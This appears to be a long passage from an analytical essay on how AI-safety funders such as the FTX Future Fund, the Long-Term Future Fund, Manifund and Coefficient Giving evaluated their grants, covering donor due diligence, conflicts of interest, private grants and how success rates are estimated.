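The most visible later evidence of what the AI grants achieved is piecemeal, and much of it comes from recipients. A complete list of the grants is also hard to assemble. Bloomberg News found roughly 200 recipients on the fund's website, but that list was incomplete because the fund updated it only quarterly and collapsed when an update was due.

Habryka wrote in his fundraising post that people at the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and Tallinn's fund had come to think more highly of Lightcone's work since giving it money. But he was trying to raise $3 million, and he was reporting other people's opinions. He also cited a 2023 Open Philanthropy survey of people it thought were doing good work, in which LessWrong and Lightcone did well relative to their budget. The survey mostly covered the period before the FTX money, so it is better evidence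 that Lightcone was a sensible choice than that this grant achieved anything.

Someone could still review the AI grants, using public records and a few emails to find out whether the summer course took place, whether AI Impacts repeated its survey and what Levine's group published. The job would be manageable because, across all causes, the 41 largest grants in the June figures accounted for 83% of the money, and the 119 smallest for about $2 million. It would be harder to find out why the grants were chosen, because the fund's internal documents are private and the regrantors are anonymous.

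FTX's best-known bet on AI was a $500 million investment in Anthropic, which *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* lists separately from the Future Fund's grants. *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (Dina, 2026) reports that by April 2026, investors were making offers that valued Anthropic at $800 billion. That valuation could be taken as evidence that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had excellent judgement about AI.

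Perhaps they did, but the share price is weak evidence of it. One very successful investment could be luck, and if Anthropic had failed in 2023, people would probably cite the same investment as proof of recklessness. The rise also does not excuse using customers' money, because the customers had not agreed to the risk and would have borne the loss. And the valuation, like the later funding for Timaeus, is very little evidence of whether anyone is safer.

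### Regret about the donor

People who worked with the fund mostly focus on Bankman-Fried when they discuss it in public. The resignation statement condemned any deception by FTX's leaders and apologised to grantees for the broken promises, but it also called the funded projects "incredible". MacAskill's long interview in April 2024, Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), covered Bankman-Fried's personality, the warning signs about him and whether he had ever believed in effective altruism.

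Whether the fund's staff were wrong to trust Bankman-Fried doesn't settle whether they chose good projects. A fair reviewer would judge each AI grant as if the money had come from an honest donor, and judge separately whether the staff should have trusted him. The scandal makes this difficult, because readers who are angry about the fraud may assume the grants were reckless too, and former staff may find it easier to regret a deception that fooled many others than to identify a bad grant of their own.

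MacAskill attributed his long silence to legal advice. In *Personal reflections on FTX*, written that same month, he said he had drafted a blog post and replies to forum comments shortly after the collapse, but his lawyers were "very opposed to speaking publicly", for reasons he did not fully understand. He still felt "pretty clueless" about what he should have done.

Lawyers often advise people who have done nothing wrong to stay silent, so the silence of former staff is poor evidence that they had something to hide. Grantees heard similar warnings. In their post about the examiner's findings, Open Philanthropy's lawyers urged readers to assume that FTX's lawyers would see any comments. Lightcone openly discussed its possible liability when it asked for donations, and a commenter on *Lightcone Infrastructure is looking for funding* worried that this might encourage someone to sue. Lightcone's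 representative replied that he had thought about it for a few hours, consulted CFAR and decided to speak anyway.

Most grantees no longer risk being sued by the FTX estate. Its deadline to sue was November 2024, and it does not appear to have asked for more time, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. The exceptions were recipients it had already sued and those who had signed agreements extending the deadline. The deadline might also be later for grantees in other countries. One in New Zealand planned to wait six years to be completely sure, though he thought a claim unlikely.

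This makes it easier to tell legal caution from embarrassment. A grantee who said nothing in 2023 was probably following sensible advice, but if a grantee still won't say in 2026 what a grant paid for, the silence needs another explanation. It might be innocent, since people forget, change jobs or don't want to be associated with FTX. Former staff may also have personal legal worries that the deadline for grantees didn't remove.

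### Whether funders should investigate their donors

Nathan Young, a forecaster and forum writer, reopened the subject on LessWrong on 23 November 2026 with *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (Young, 2026). He thought AI safety might be entering another period of freewheeling regranting like 2022. He set the fraud aside and asked what mistakes the Future Fund and the people around it had made, including the most harmful grants. The early replies came only from Young and Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, and neither named a harmful grant.

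In August, Dina reported that stock market listings by Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies could bring effective altruist causes tens of billions of dollars in new money. Anthropic looked like an especially large source because its leaders have close ties to effective altruism.

Young's main complaint was that nobody had investigated the donors. He thought it "obvious in hindsight" that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, should have set money aside to investigate Bankman-Fried, and Moskovitz and Tuna as well, though he admitted this would have been awkward. He then asked how to fund similar investigations today of Coefficient Giving, Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund and the grantmaking programme Lightcone Commons. He invited investigative journalists to apply to Lightcone Commons, wanting them to know that "semi adversarial" work could get funding, and asked whether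 funders would listen to unwelcome findings.

His phrase "obvious in hindsight" is a reason for caution. Sequoia Capital, Tiger Global and a large Canadian pension fund had invested in FTX. A lawyer told Bloomberg News that nonprofits could hardly be expected to find what such investors had missed.

But at least two organisations turned the Future Fund down. MITRE, an American research organisation, decided not to finalise a $485,000 grant offered in May 2022. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, was offered $7.5 million in July, but its trustees rejected the money after due diligence, its founder told Fortune (2022). Neither organisation explained why, so they may have spotted real problems at FTX or had some unrelated objection. FTX's collapse probably makes their decisions look wiser than they would have looked if it had survived.

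An investigator could also have talked to people who had left Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, in 2018. In the discussion under Beckstead and colleagues' resignation statement, one of them accused him of "a flagrant disregard for legal structures and safeguards". Another former employee disputed parts of the story and said there was no elaborate conspiracy. Kerry Vaughan, who had heard about the dispute from friends, believed the concerns had circulated among leading effective altruists and had reached some of the fund's team. Vaughan's account is second-hand, and all three wrote after the collapse. Still, a few interviews in early 2022 might have turned up serious complaints about how Bankman-Fried handled money, though not proof of fraud.

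It is less clear what a funder should do with complaints like these. Suppose one large donor in twenty is hiding something serious, and an investigator raises the alarm about half of those donors and a tenth of the honest ones. Out of a hundred donors, two or three alarms would be justified and nine or ten would be false. Refusing money after every alarm would cost AI safety a lot of honest donations. A funder could lose fewer of them by asking the donor for cash before promising grants. In 2022 this would have protected people like Kettnaker from broken promises, but it would not have protected anyone from clawbacks.

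Investigating current funders is harder because somebody has to pay for it. An investigator who depends on Coefficient Giving for her next grant has a reason to go easy on it, and one paid by a rival has a reason to be harsh. Several funders could pay into a common pool in advance and give up any power to withdraw the money or block publication. The World Bank's evaluators already have some of this independence. A pool would not make funders act on the findings, which Young also asked about.

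Chen proposed an "AI safety court" that would hear complaints within the field, publish its verdicts and reasoning, and be quicker and easier to use than ordinary courts. Such a court would suit disputes in which someone has complained, but FTX's customers did not know they had anything to complain about.

### Missed grants and secret regrantors

Chen thought the major errors around FTX regranting were errors of omission. He gave no examples, but Young's proposal to pay someone to investigate Bankman-Fried could count as one, since the payment would have been a grant. Chen may be right, because the fund rejected 96% of its open-call applications, often quickly, and some of those projects may have done well elsewhere. A reviewer could check by tracing the rejected applications that scored highly.

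It is also the more comfortable conclusion for people who took part. Chen and Young were both close to the events. Regrantors had arranged a $1 million investment in Manifold Markets, the prediction-market company Chen co-founded, and the June update listed a proposal from Young among those the team found interesting. Young wrote that he wished he had done better himself.

They also discussed whether the fund should have kept its regrantors' names secret. Chen respected that decision but suspected the secrecy hadn't really worked. Manifund names its regrantors. Forum users had argued about the secrecy in July 2022. Some thought a public list would let applicants tailor proposals to particular regrantors, or shop around until one funded a harmful project. Another feared that regrantors would suspect every new acquaintance of wanting money, but accepted that secrecy made favouritism easier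 and accountability weaker.

Young had heard reports that friend groups had started to perform for the regrantors among them, and at least one story of a regrantor giving money to people they found attractive. He gave no names or details and did not claim to have seen either himself. If the first report is true, secrecy prevented outsiders from watching for favouritism but did not stop friends from courting the regrantors. The fund screened regrants for conflicts of interest, but only through a quick check by staff who had chosen the regrantors and wanted the programme to succeed.

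Young suggested stricter reporting of conflicts of interest, backed by prediction markets on whether each of Lightcone's evaluators would fail to declare a conflict that people later judged important. If the price was high, the funder would know to look more closely at that person's grants. But traders would need to know about friendships and romances that are mostly private, and someone would have to decide which undeclared conflicts mattered. Publishing the regrantors' names is simpler. Unsuccessful applicants, who have the most reason to look for favouritism, would then know whose grants to check, although some friendships would remain hidden.

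## Small grants reviewed by an outsider and by the funders themselves

The Future Fund collapsed before most of its grants could show results, but the Long-Term Future Fund ran for nine years. For part of that time its managers published their reasons for choosing grants, so an outsider could check whether the grants had done what the managers hoped. Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher, tried this in June 2021 in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, which appears to be the only outside review of a whole batch of the fund's grants.

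### What Sempere could find out

Sempere chose the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019. Before then, Beckstead ran the fund, gave mostly to established organisations and explained little. A new team that included Habryka made more speculative grants and wrote much more about them. In the April 2019 round, the managers voted independently, discussed the candidates and gave $875,150 to 21 grantees, according to the fund's *April 2019: Long-Term Future Fund Grants and Recommendations* (2019). By mid-2021, grantees from both rounds had had about two years or more to produce something.

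For each grantee, Sempere briefly searched Google and two forums, then judged whether the grant had achieved its stated purpose, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. He contacted few people, partly to limit the effort and partly to see how much an outsider could learn without help.

| Sempere's rating | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
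| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Not rated because of a conflict of interest | 5 | $195,000 |

He found a success rate of "30 to 40%" intuitively disappointing, though he thought it might reflect the right amount of risk for hits-based giving. It is unclear how he got that figure. Of the 23 grants he rated, 11 met or beat expectations, which is 48%, or 65% without the six he could learn little about. The grants that beat expectations make up 26% of all 23, or 35% without those six.

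Those six obscure grants received more money than the grants in any other row. If all six succeeded, the success rate was 74%. At first Sempere tended to treat a lack of information as a bad sign. When he followed some up, he learned that a few grantees had produced work but hadn't published it, or had put it somewhere hard to find, so an online search can rarely confirm that a project produced nothing.

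Sempere published only two of his 23 ratings, and both are favourable. One was for a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the two years after it averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but admitted that he could not measure what mattered, which was whether the videos produced researchers or donors or changed society. The other rating was for a $50,000 grant for Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow. Its organiser told Sempere that the money had kept it open until 2020, and he rated the grant as successful as expected.

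He shared the full list with some of the fund's managers, some of whom found it at least somewhat useful. He kept it from the public because a grantee might find a bad rating unfair or stressful, and because a wrong rating could hurt somebody who had taken a sensible risk. That was considerate, especially since he relied on quick searches, but it means readers cannot check any of the six unfavourable ratings or learn what sort of project tended to fail. He did say that people who had already done similar work seemed to do much better.

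His categories also fit hits-based giving poorly. A grant that slightly beat modest expectations and one that transformed a field would both go in the top row. A commenter pointed out that one grant could account for 99% of what the 23 grants achieved, and that Sempere could have rated that grant a disappointment. Another commenter worried that the fund had too many successes and so was not taking enough risk. Sempere agreed that leaving out the total value was one of the weaker parts of the review.

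### A reviewer with ties to the fund

Sempere was an outsider in that he had not chosen the grants. But the fund had given him $41,337 for independent research, according to its *November 2020: Long-Term Future Fund Grants* (2020), about seven months before he published his review. He skipped grants where he saw a conflict of interest, but did not mention his own grant in the review.

Ozzie Gooen, who suggested the review, runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, where Sempere also worked. By June 2022 the institute had received more than $650,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $200,000 from the Future Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute*. The Long-Term Future Fund also got money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, including $675,000 from Jaan Tallinn, as Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported in *July 2021* (2021). So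 the reviewer's institute and the fund he reviewed shared a donor. The Future Fund, which was led by the Long-Term Future Fund's former head, gave its money after the review.

These ties probably gave Sempere a reason to be lenient, since he might have wanted another grant. He still called the success rate disappointing in public and shared his unfavourable ratings with the managers. He and Gooen also had an interest in showing that evaluations were worth paying for, because they were considering doing more. Gooen nevertheless said that few of the results had surprised him, and that anyone who often read the two forums could probably have guessed most of them.

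The executive director of EA Funds, which ran the fund, thanked Sempere and encouraged others to criticise it. One commenter suggested paying $2,000 for any review that forum users rated highly enough, whatever its conclusions. EA Funds does not appear to have done this.

### What the fund's chair admitted

Two years later, the fund's chair, Asya Bergal, published *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023). She explained that she was stepping down and described what she thought had gone wrong since she took charge in February 2021.

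Bergal's main complaint was that the fund had become slow and unreliable. It made 34 grants from 211 applications in 2020, and 263 grants from 878 applications in the year to March 2023. Most of its managers had other jobs and worked on it for three to ten hours a week, and nobody formally supervised them. The median applicant waited 29 days for an answer between January 2022 and April 2023. The average wait across the fund's whole history was 54 days, because a few people had waited very long. Bergal had pushed to let people apply at any time. She still thought this had brought in better grants, but it also gave the managers far more deadlines to track. She accepted "a fair share of the blame" and apologised to the applicants.

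Bergal also regretted that managers no longer discussed grants much. She said a "lively epistemic forum" had become a "solitary grantmaking machine". For most applications, one manager now did the evaluation and Bergal checked it.

These faults are specific, and Bergal took responsibility for several of them, but almost all concern how the fund treated applicants. She wrote that she had no particular reason to think the quality of its grants had declined. But the fund was making nearly eight times as many grants, with part-time staff who rarely talked to each other, and that seems like a reason to think so. Her confidence may have been justified, but she offered no evidence for it. She listed seven grants or grantees that she considered great, including Miles, and did not name a bad one.

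It is hard to tell whether leaving made it easier for her to be candid, because she was still the fund's chair and the fund was trying to raise at least $10 million. She also worked at Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023). After readers of her draft said it made her seem negative about the fund overall, she clarified that she thought it had done a lot of good.

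Rebecca Kagan, who had already left the fund, went further in a comment on Bergal's post. She said the managers had so little time that they relied on their personal networks, which made it much easier for people they knew to get money than for promising strangers. She said they also found it hard to assess ambitious new organisations, and tended to defer to Open Philanthropy's opinion when they did. She had left because of other work, but did not return because she had become sceptical of a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision.

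Kagan criticised the choice of grants, which Bergal had not done. This fits the idea that people speak more freely after they leave, but two people are not much evidence, and Kagan did not name a bad grant either.

### Notes written before and after

The fund's managers revealed more when they discussed individual grants. The report by Bergal and colleagues covers January 2022 to April 2023 and includes some notes that the managers wrote at different times. Linchuan Zhang had recommended $200,000 for Austin Chen and the other founders of Manifold Markets. In March 2022 he wrote that he was mainly investing in a capable team and had felt shaky about the decision. In June 2023 he added that the team had done as well as he expected or somewhat better, but that he had grown more confused about the grant's value, partly because money had become scarcer since FTX collapsed.

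This is good practice, because readers can compare his later verdict with his original reasons. Zhang did the same for a $71,000 grant to Solomon Sia, who was looking for ways to improve American regulation of prediction markets. Zhang was unsure how happy to be with the result, but still thought the decision had been good given what he knew at the time. Caleb Parikh said he had not yet reviewed what came of $72,827 for a workshop in Japan. He had doubted the judgement of the organiser's chief executive, and whether the money would pay for anything that wouldn't have happened anyway. He had therefore valued the grant at about a quarter of what it might otherwise have been worth.

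Most of the fund's grants were not reviewed this way. Bergal and colleagues did estimate that 28% of the grants the fund made earlier in 2022 would not have met the higher standard it adopted at the end of that year. The fund had less money by then, so this does not mean that the grants were mistakes. But the managers evidently had scores for their grants, and could have checked whether the low-scoring ones did worse.

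### How far the private grants could change the record

In November 2021 EA Funds began letting applicants choose whether it would report their grants publicly, as Bergal and a colleague announced in *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* (2021). Asking for privacy would very rarely affect the funding decision for an individual or a new organisation, but it might slightly reduce an established organisation's chances.

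At first, few grantees asked for no public report. The fund's *December 2021: Long-Term Future Fund Grants* (2021) reports that 2 of 34 had done so. Of the $12.16 million the fund paid out in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, $1.41 million went to 52 grantees who asked for no public report.

If each of the 52 had one grant, a reviewer relying on public reports could see 275 grants and would miss 16% of the total. If a proportion *p* of the public grants and a proportion *q* of the private ones succeeded, the overall success rate is (275*p* + 52*q*) ÷ 327. If the reviewer finds that 40% of the public grants succeeded, the true overall rate depends on the private grants as follows.

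| Success rate of the private grants | Success rate of all 327 grants |
|---|---|
| 0% | 34% |
| 20% | 37% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 100% | 50% |

The two extremes are very unlikely, so the private grants alone would probably change the result by only a few points. Grantees also asked for privacy when they applied, so they were not hiding failures that had already happened. Many did not want to be publicly associated with effective altruism or with worries about human extinction. The private grants averaged about $27,000, compared with $39,000 for the rest.

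Missing results are a bigger problem than missing grants. Sempere learned very little about 26% of the grants he rated. If the same were true of the 275 public grants here, a reviewer would know the outcomes of only about 203 of the 327 grants, leaving 124 unknown. If 40% of the known grants succeeded, the success rate for all 327 could be anywhere from 25% to 63%.

A success rate is also a poor measure of a fund that depends on rare hits. If 2% of its grants were hits, and private grants were as likely to be hits as public ones, there would be a 65% chance that the 52 private grants included at least one. A reviewer might therefore miss a grant worth more than dozens of the others. Parikh, who ran EA Funds, later said that the fund's notable grants for public advocacy were private, which he thought very unfortunate. Only the fund's managers could take those grants into account when judging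 its record.

Bergal defended the policy because it gave the fund access to better grants, which she cared about more than informing the public. That may well have been the right choice for a small fund whose applicants often had careers to protect. She was less happy with her decision to stop requiring managers to write detailed reports. She had hoped they would do it voluntarily, but admitted that this was obviously never going to happen without encouragement from her. EA Funds set up a public database that lists each grant's recipient and amount, with a short summary of the project. It doesn't include the managers' reasons, so readers can't easily find out what the fund expected from each grant.

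### The video game

In 2024 a forum user called Nicolae searched that database and picked out a $100,000 grant that the fund had awarded to Lone Pine Games in July 2022. The grant was for developing and marketing a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI system that will let people switch it off. Nicolae reported in *Review of past grants* that almost two years later there was no mention of the game online.

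Habryka replied that he had been the main evaluator. He said the lack of output made the grant "bad in-retrospect", though the developer might still publish something, and that he probably wouldn't make it again. He also defended the decision, saying that the fund had made it when money was plentiful and good opportunities were scarce, and that most early-stage projects of this kind produce nothing. At market rates, he said, $100,000 pays for about two to five months of a competent software engineer's time.

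Grant investigators rarely call a named grant a failure in public, as he did in his answer. He did so only after an outsider had found it, but he answered directly and did not blame the developer.

Several commenters pointed out that one bad grant is weak evidence about the hundreds of others. Nicolae claimed to have found many worse cases, mostly online creators who had made very little, people who needed large sums to change careers, and independent researchers who had published no papers. He did not list them. Parikh asked to see them so he could compare them with the fund's internal reports.

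Sempere had lacked those reports. Grantees sent the fund an update every six months, so its staff probably knew what had happened to many projects that looked like failures to outsiders. For instance, Parikh believed that the game's developer had worked the promised hours, which no outsider could have known. Sempere had suggested in 2021 that EA Funds could use such updates to make reviews routine.

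Parikh agreed that EA Funds should publish more retrospectives. He said it had commissioned some work of this kind but was "unhappy with the results", and that he was trying to find a better approach. He may have meant that the work was poor or that its conclusions were unwelcome. The first seems more likely, since he was answering a critic and didn't need to mention the work. EA Funds could have settled the question by publishing the work with its objections. The previous year, EA Funds had said that it was evaluating its grants to people learning new skills and expected to publish the results eventually.

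The fund does not appear to have published either review before it closed in August 2026. Parikh's announcement, *Closing the LTFF*, gives reasons for closing that have little to do with how past grants turned out. Other funders now made similar grants, the managers had other work they valued more, and some of their favourite grants had created legal risks for the charity that housed the fund. He also thought full-time grantmakers rarely develop a deep understanding of a field, because they spend too little time doing the work themselves. When EA Funds introduced the successor, it called the LTFF "highly impactful". As evidence, it cited the fund's size (more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million) and the many projects that had received their first funding from it.

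The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, plans to publish a report every quarter, with the first due before the end of 2026. The reports will break its grants down by size, subject and assessed impact. The totals will combine private and public grants, so outsiders may still be unable to tell whether the private ones did better or worse.

### Manifund's six examples

Manifund has been more willing to review itself. At the end of 2023, it gave each of its programmes a mark out of ten. It gave its regrantors with small budgets 8 and those with large budgets 7. It tried to let investors buy stakes in entries to an Open Philanthropy essay contest, but gave that attempt 2 and called it "kind of a flop". Some regrantors with large budgets left their spending until the last weeks of the year and offered more money than Manifund had, so it rejected two grants that it would normally have approved.

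Manifund did not explain what would have earned a 10. The experiment that flopped was cheap, and few people had a stake in it. The review did not describe any individual regrant as a failure.

In 2025, Jesse Richardson, who had recently joined Manifund, published a more detailed review called *What makes a good "regrant"?* He discussed three grants he admired and three he thought were a poor fit for the programme.

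| Recipient | Regrantors | Amount | Richardson's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | Evan Hubinger and three others | $143,200 | Success: the first money for a new research agenda |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology | Joel Becker and Hubinger | $37,000 | Success: covered the AI company DeepSeek early |
| A 2024 overview of AI safety research | Neel Nanda and Ryan Kidd | $9,000 | Success: helped attract other donors |
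| Epoch AI, for a confidential test of AI models | Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | Poor fit: might speed up AI progress |
| AI Frontiers, a publication | Dan Hendrycks | $250,000 | Poor fit: Hendrycks funded his own organisation's project |
| SaferAI, a policy group | Adam Gleave | $100,000 | Poor fit: might be growing too fast |

Richardson called the post his "low-confidence, hot takes", and he was careful in places. He thought Timaeus would probably have received its later money anyway, but credited the regrantors with helping it start several months sooner. He admitted he was not well placed to judge its research. He also reported that the 2024 overview got about half as many upvotes as the previous year's, and that the planned version for policymakers was never made. He added that Nanda, who had helped pay for the overview, was less enthusiastic about the grant than he was.

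Unlike the Future Fund, Manifund names its regrantors, so readers can see who was responsible for each decision and where the regrantors disagreed with the review. Gleave still defended his grant to SaferAI, arguing that SaferAI was one of very few policy groups to have had any success in the European Union and could not take Open Philanthropy's money.

But none of the six had failed. Chen, Manifund's founder, added a note that he was not calling the last three bad, only poor examples of what regranting does best. He added that some of the recipients deserved much more money. Two of the three were too new to have failed. AI Frontiers had launched two weeks before the review, and Gleave had funded SaferAI only that February. Richardson judged the successes mostly by their later results, and the poor fits mostly by features already visible when the regrantors chose them. A project that took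 the money in 2023 and produced nothing would not have appeared on either list.

He called the first three some of Manifund's favourites but did not otherwise explain how he picked the six. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants worth $5.1 million by mid-2026. Manifund had made about 185 of them, worth roughly $3.1 million, before April 2025, and the six projects had received about a quarter of that money. Because he gave three examples of each kind, the balance would look the same whether 10% or 90% of the programme's grants had gone well.

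For this reason, readers can learn what Manifund values from the review but can hardly use it to judge how often Manifund succeeds. Manifund published it while looking for donors to the 2025 programme, and some criticism probably made it more persuasive. Still, Manifund criticised specific grants made by well-known people whose goodwill it needed, which the Long-Term Future Fund rarely did without prompting.

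### How a poor fit became a top hit

Hendrycks objected to Richardson's choice of AI Frontiers. According to a note in the review, he argued that an earlier grant of his would be a better example because it was similar and had had more time to produce results. That grant funded a project to build the WMDP benchmark, a set of questions that measures how much an AI model knows about making weapons and attacking computers.

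When Manifund asked for donations in 2026, it listed that $190,000 grant among its greatest successes. The benchmark had become the standard one for research on removing dangerous knowledge from models. Manifund did not mention Richardson's worry about regrantors funding their own organisations' projects. If Hendrycks was right that the two grants were alike, Manifund counted this one as a success because of its results, despite having criticised the other on principle.

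Both judgements can be correct, since a grant can be a poor use of a regranting programme and still pay for something valuable. A donor deciding whether to support regranting needs to hear both, but the 2026 post covered only successes. Manifund had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank all its past regrants, and featured six of the top eight. The post linked to the full ranking, which is more than most funders offer, but did not discuss the lowest-ranked grants.

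The largest success on the list depends on a generous calculation. In *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), Manifund claimed that the money for Timaeus had grown 53-fold. It credited Timaeus with 20% of the $160 million grant to Resolution, or $32 million, and divided that by the $599,700 Timaeus had raised in 2023. It called 20% conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus.

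If Timaeus deserves 5%, the return is 13-fold and the regrantors' $143,200 becomes $1.9 million. If it deserves half, the return is 133-fold and the stake is worth $19 million. The stake exceeds the $5.2 million that Manifund has spent on regranting only if Timaeus deserves more than about 14%. Nobody can measure that share, so the calculation could support many different conclusions about the programme. But Manifund stated the 20% openly, so readers can try other figures.

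In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, a Manifund regrantor described examining decisions more carefully when making them in public, partly for fear of looking foolish in front of professional peers. The same fear could make it harder to admit later that a grant had failed. Manifund also depends on its regrantors' reputations to attract donors, and Chen acknowledged that famous names made it easier to raise money. A funder that advertises its regrantors' good taste has more to lose by publishing their mistakes.

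No outsider appears to have reviewed either funder's grants as a whole in 2025 or 2026. Manifund's would be easier to review, because its list is public and most of its regrantors are still available to answer questions. Sempere would have a conflict of interest, since Manifund made him a regrantor in 2023. A reviewer without such ties could draw forty grants at random from the list and ask each recipient what the money had paid for. If 40% had succeeded, she could be fairly confident that the rate for the whole programme was within about 15 percentage points of that. She would probably miss the rare big successes, but Manifund has already publicized those.

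## What Coefficient Giving says about its record as a whole

Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, about 200 times what Manifund has ever spent on regranting. Coefficient Giving rarely publishes reviews of single grants, so the best guide to its view of its own record is a series of annual letters by Alexander Berger, who became its sole chief executive in July 2023.

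### Money that came too late

Berger (2025) makes the clearest admission about AI in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. He reported that Open Philanthropy had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, and wrote, "In retrospect, I think that rate of spending was too slow." He said the organisation should have expanded this work earlier and was now trying to catch up.

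Berger gave two reasons. First, Open Philanthropy struggled to hire senior people, and its search for an experienced outsider to run the technical grants failed before Peter Favaloro took them over in late 2024. Second, the returns on its earlier technical grants had disappointed it, and he thought it had been slow to revise that view once more capable models let researchers test dangers that they could previously only theorise about.

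In this case, the funding decisions that followed clearly matched the verdict. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts technical AI safety giving at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. Favaloro's team had published a detailed list of the research it wanted to fund, and the organisation had changed its approval process so that the team could move faster.

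Berger admitted that Open Philanthropy had spent too little, but he did not say how much it should have spent. If the 2025 level would also have been right for 2024, it underspent by $111 million in 2024. But if, as he says, the research became much more useful only when the models improved, the mistake may not go back as far as, say, 2020, when spending heavily might have bought more of the disappointing projects.

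This kind of omission is fairly easy to admit, partly because it embarrasses no grantee. The remedy is also to give away more money, which Berger wanted to do anyway, and donors may be more willing to increase their giving to a funder that says it was too cautious than to one that says it backed the wrong researchers. Still, he was admitting to something that mattered, because under hits-based giving one missed success can be a bigger loss than dozens of failed grants.

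Readers would learn more from the disappointing grants. Open Philanthropy had been funding technical safety research for most of a decade, and its leaders were apparently unimpressed enough with the results to hold back. Berger neither named the projects nor said what had gone wrong with them. Some may have been mistakes to fund, but he mentioned them in the letter only to help explain something Open Philanthropy had failed to do.

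He was also judging mostly other people's work. By his own account, he had spent most of his time at the organisation on global health and similar causes, and at first doubted that the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. But he was in charge in 2024, so he did not put all the blame on his predecessors. In the 2026 letter he went further and wrote that people who expected advanced AI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had.

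A year before the admission about technical safety, Berger (2024) described two other omissions in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*. One was slow hiring. Between 2019 and 2022, Open Philanthropy's grants to reduce global catastrophic risks, mainly from AI and pandemics, grew more than sevenfold, while the number of staff making them only doubled. On average, each staff member was therefore granting at least three and a half times as much money. A shortage of senior staff was also one of Berger's reasons for the low spending of 2024, so the problem continued after he first acknowledged it.

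The other omission was lead poisoning. Open Philanthropy had considered the subject since 2019 and commissioned a report that came out in 2021, but took another two and a half years to start work in earnest, making only three lead-related grants in the meantime. According to Berger, staff first assumed that GiveWell, which recommends charities, was covering the problem, then spent nine months on further research, and then put off hiring until they knew their budget. He thought each choice had seemed reasonable, but that together they added up to a "painfully long delay".

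This is much more useful than the passage on AI because another funder could recognise the same pattern in its own meetings. Berger could have given a similar history for technical safety, including the year someone first argued for more money and why that was turned down.

Berger came closest to suggesting that AI safety work had done harm when he wrote about politics. In 2024 California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill, and an organised lobby against such laws emerged. Berger wondered whether "avoidable oversteps from safety advocates" had contributed to the backlash, and he added in a footnote that the bill's original version seemed to have mobilised some thoughtful opponents. He did not say whether Open Philanthropy had funded any of the advocates he meant. If it had, those grants would be an example of the kind Luke Muehlhauser worried about in 2020, which might help or might hurt.

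### A list of wins for a new name

The 2026 letter includes a short list of the organisation's biggest successes. Berger says that he had struggled for years to describe its record crisply, and that his team drew up the list to prepare for the change of name in November 2025. The new name was partly meant to reflect the organisation's growing work with donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, the change came with an offer of free advice to anyone wanting to donate significant amounts. So the list was partly an advertisement, and it is unsurprising that it leaves out failures.

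The entries for other causes contain numbers or name a result that others can look up. According to the letter, grants to proven health programmes have saved over 100,000 lives, and grants for farm animals have improved the lives of more than 3 billion animals. Trials that the organisation supported led to the rollout of a malaria vaccine, and the housing groups it funded helped win new laws in New York and California. On AI, Coefficient Giving says it "jumpstarted the field" of safety and security from 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, and that its grantees later did work that defined the field.

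That is probably true, since very few other philanthropists funded such work in 2015. But it is a claim about building a field, and it doesn't show that the field has made anyone safer. It is also hard to see what evidence could count against the claim, since a field with more people and more papers would satisfy it even if most of the papers were useless.

The 2024 letter had been more specific. It credited grantees with contributing to Britain's AI Safety Summit and an American executive order on AI, and pointed to the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. A year later, Berger reported that the follow-up summit in France had sidelined safety and that politicians had lost interest in the subject. The 2026 list contains no AI policy wins, perhaps because it has only five entries for the whole organisation. It therefore doesn't show whether the 2023 policy grants still look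 like successes.

The extinction statement also shows how two funders can claim the same success. FTX had funded the Center for AI Safety too, so a defender of the Future Fund could list the statement as one of its successes. If both funders took full credit, they would together claim more than the statement's value.

Berger's main example in AI is MATS, which trains people to do safety research. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a side project, run by some students connected with Stanford, that later became MATS. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, accepts 4% to 7% of applicants, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

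This looks like an early hit. Its size depends on what the alumni would have done without the programme. MATS turns away more than nine in ten applicants, so it can choose people who are already able and determined, many of whom would have entered the field anyway. If 50 people in a cohort of 100 would have done so, MATS added 30 people to the field, but if 75 would have, it added only five.

MATS could find out with the comparison that Parker Whitfill suggested to the Future Fund. At those acceptance rates, a cohort of 100 implies roughly 1,400 to 2,500 applicants, so many must have only just missed a place. Suppose MATS followed 100 of them and found 60% working in the field a few years later, against 80% of those it accepted. Luck alone would be very unlikely to produce that gap. MATS might still have picked the more committed applicants, but the comparison would be much better evidence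 than the 80% alone.

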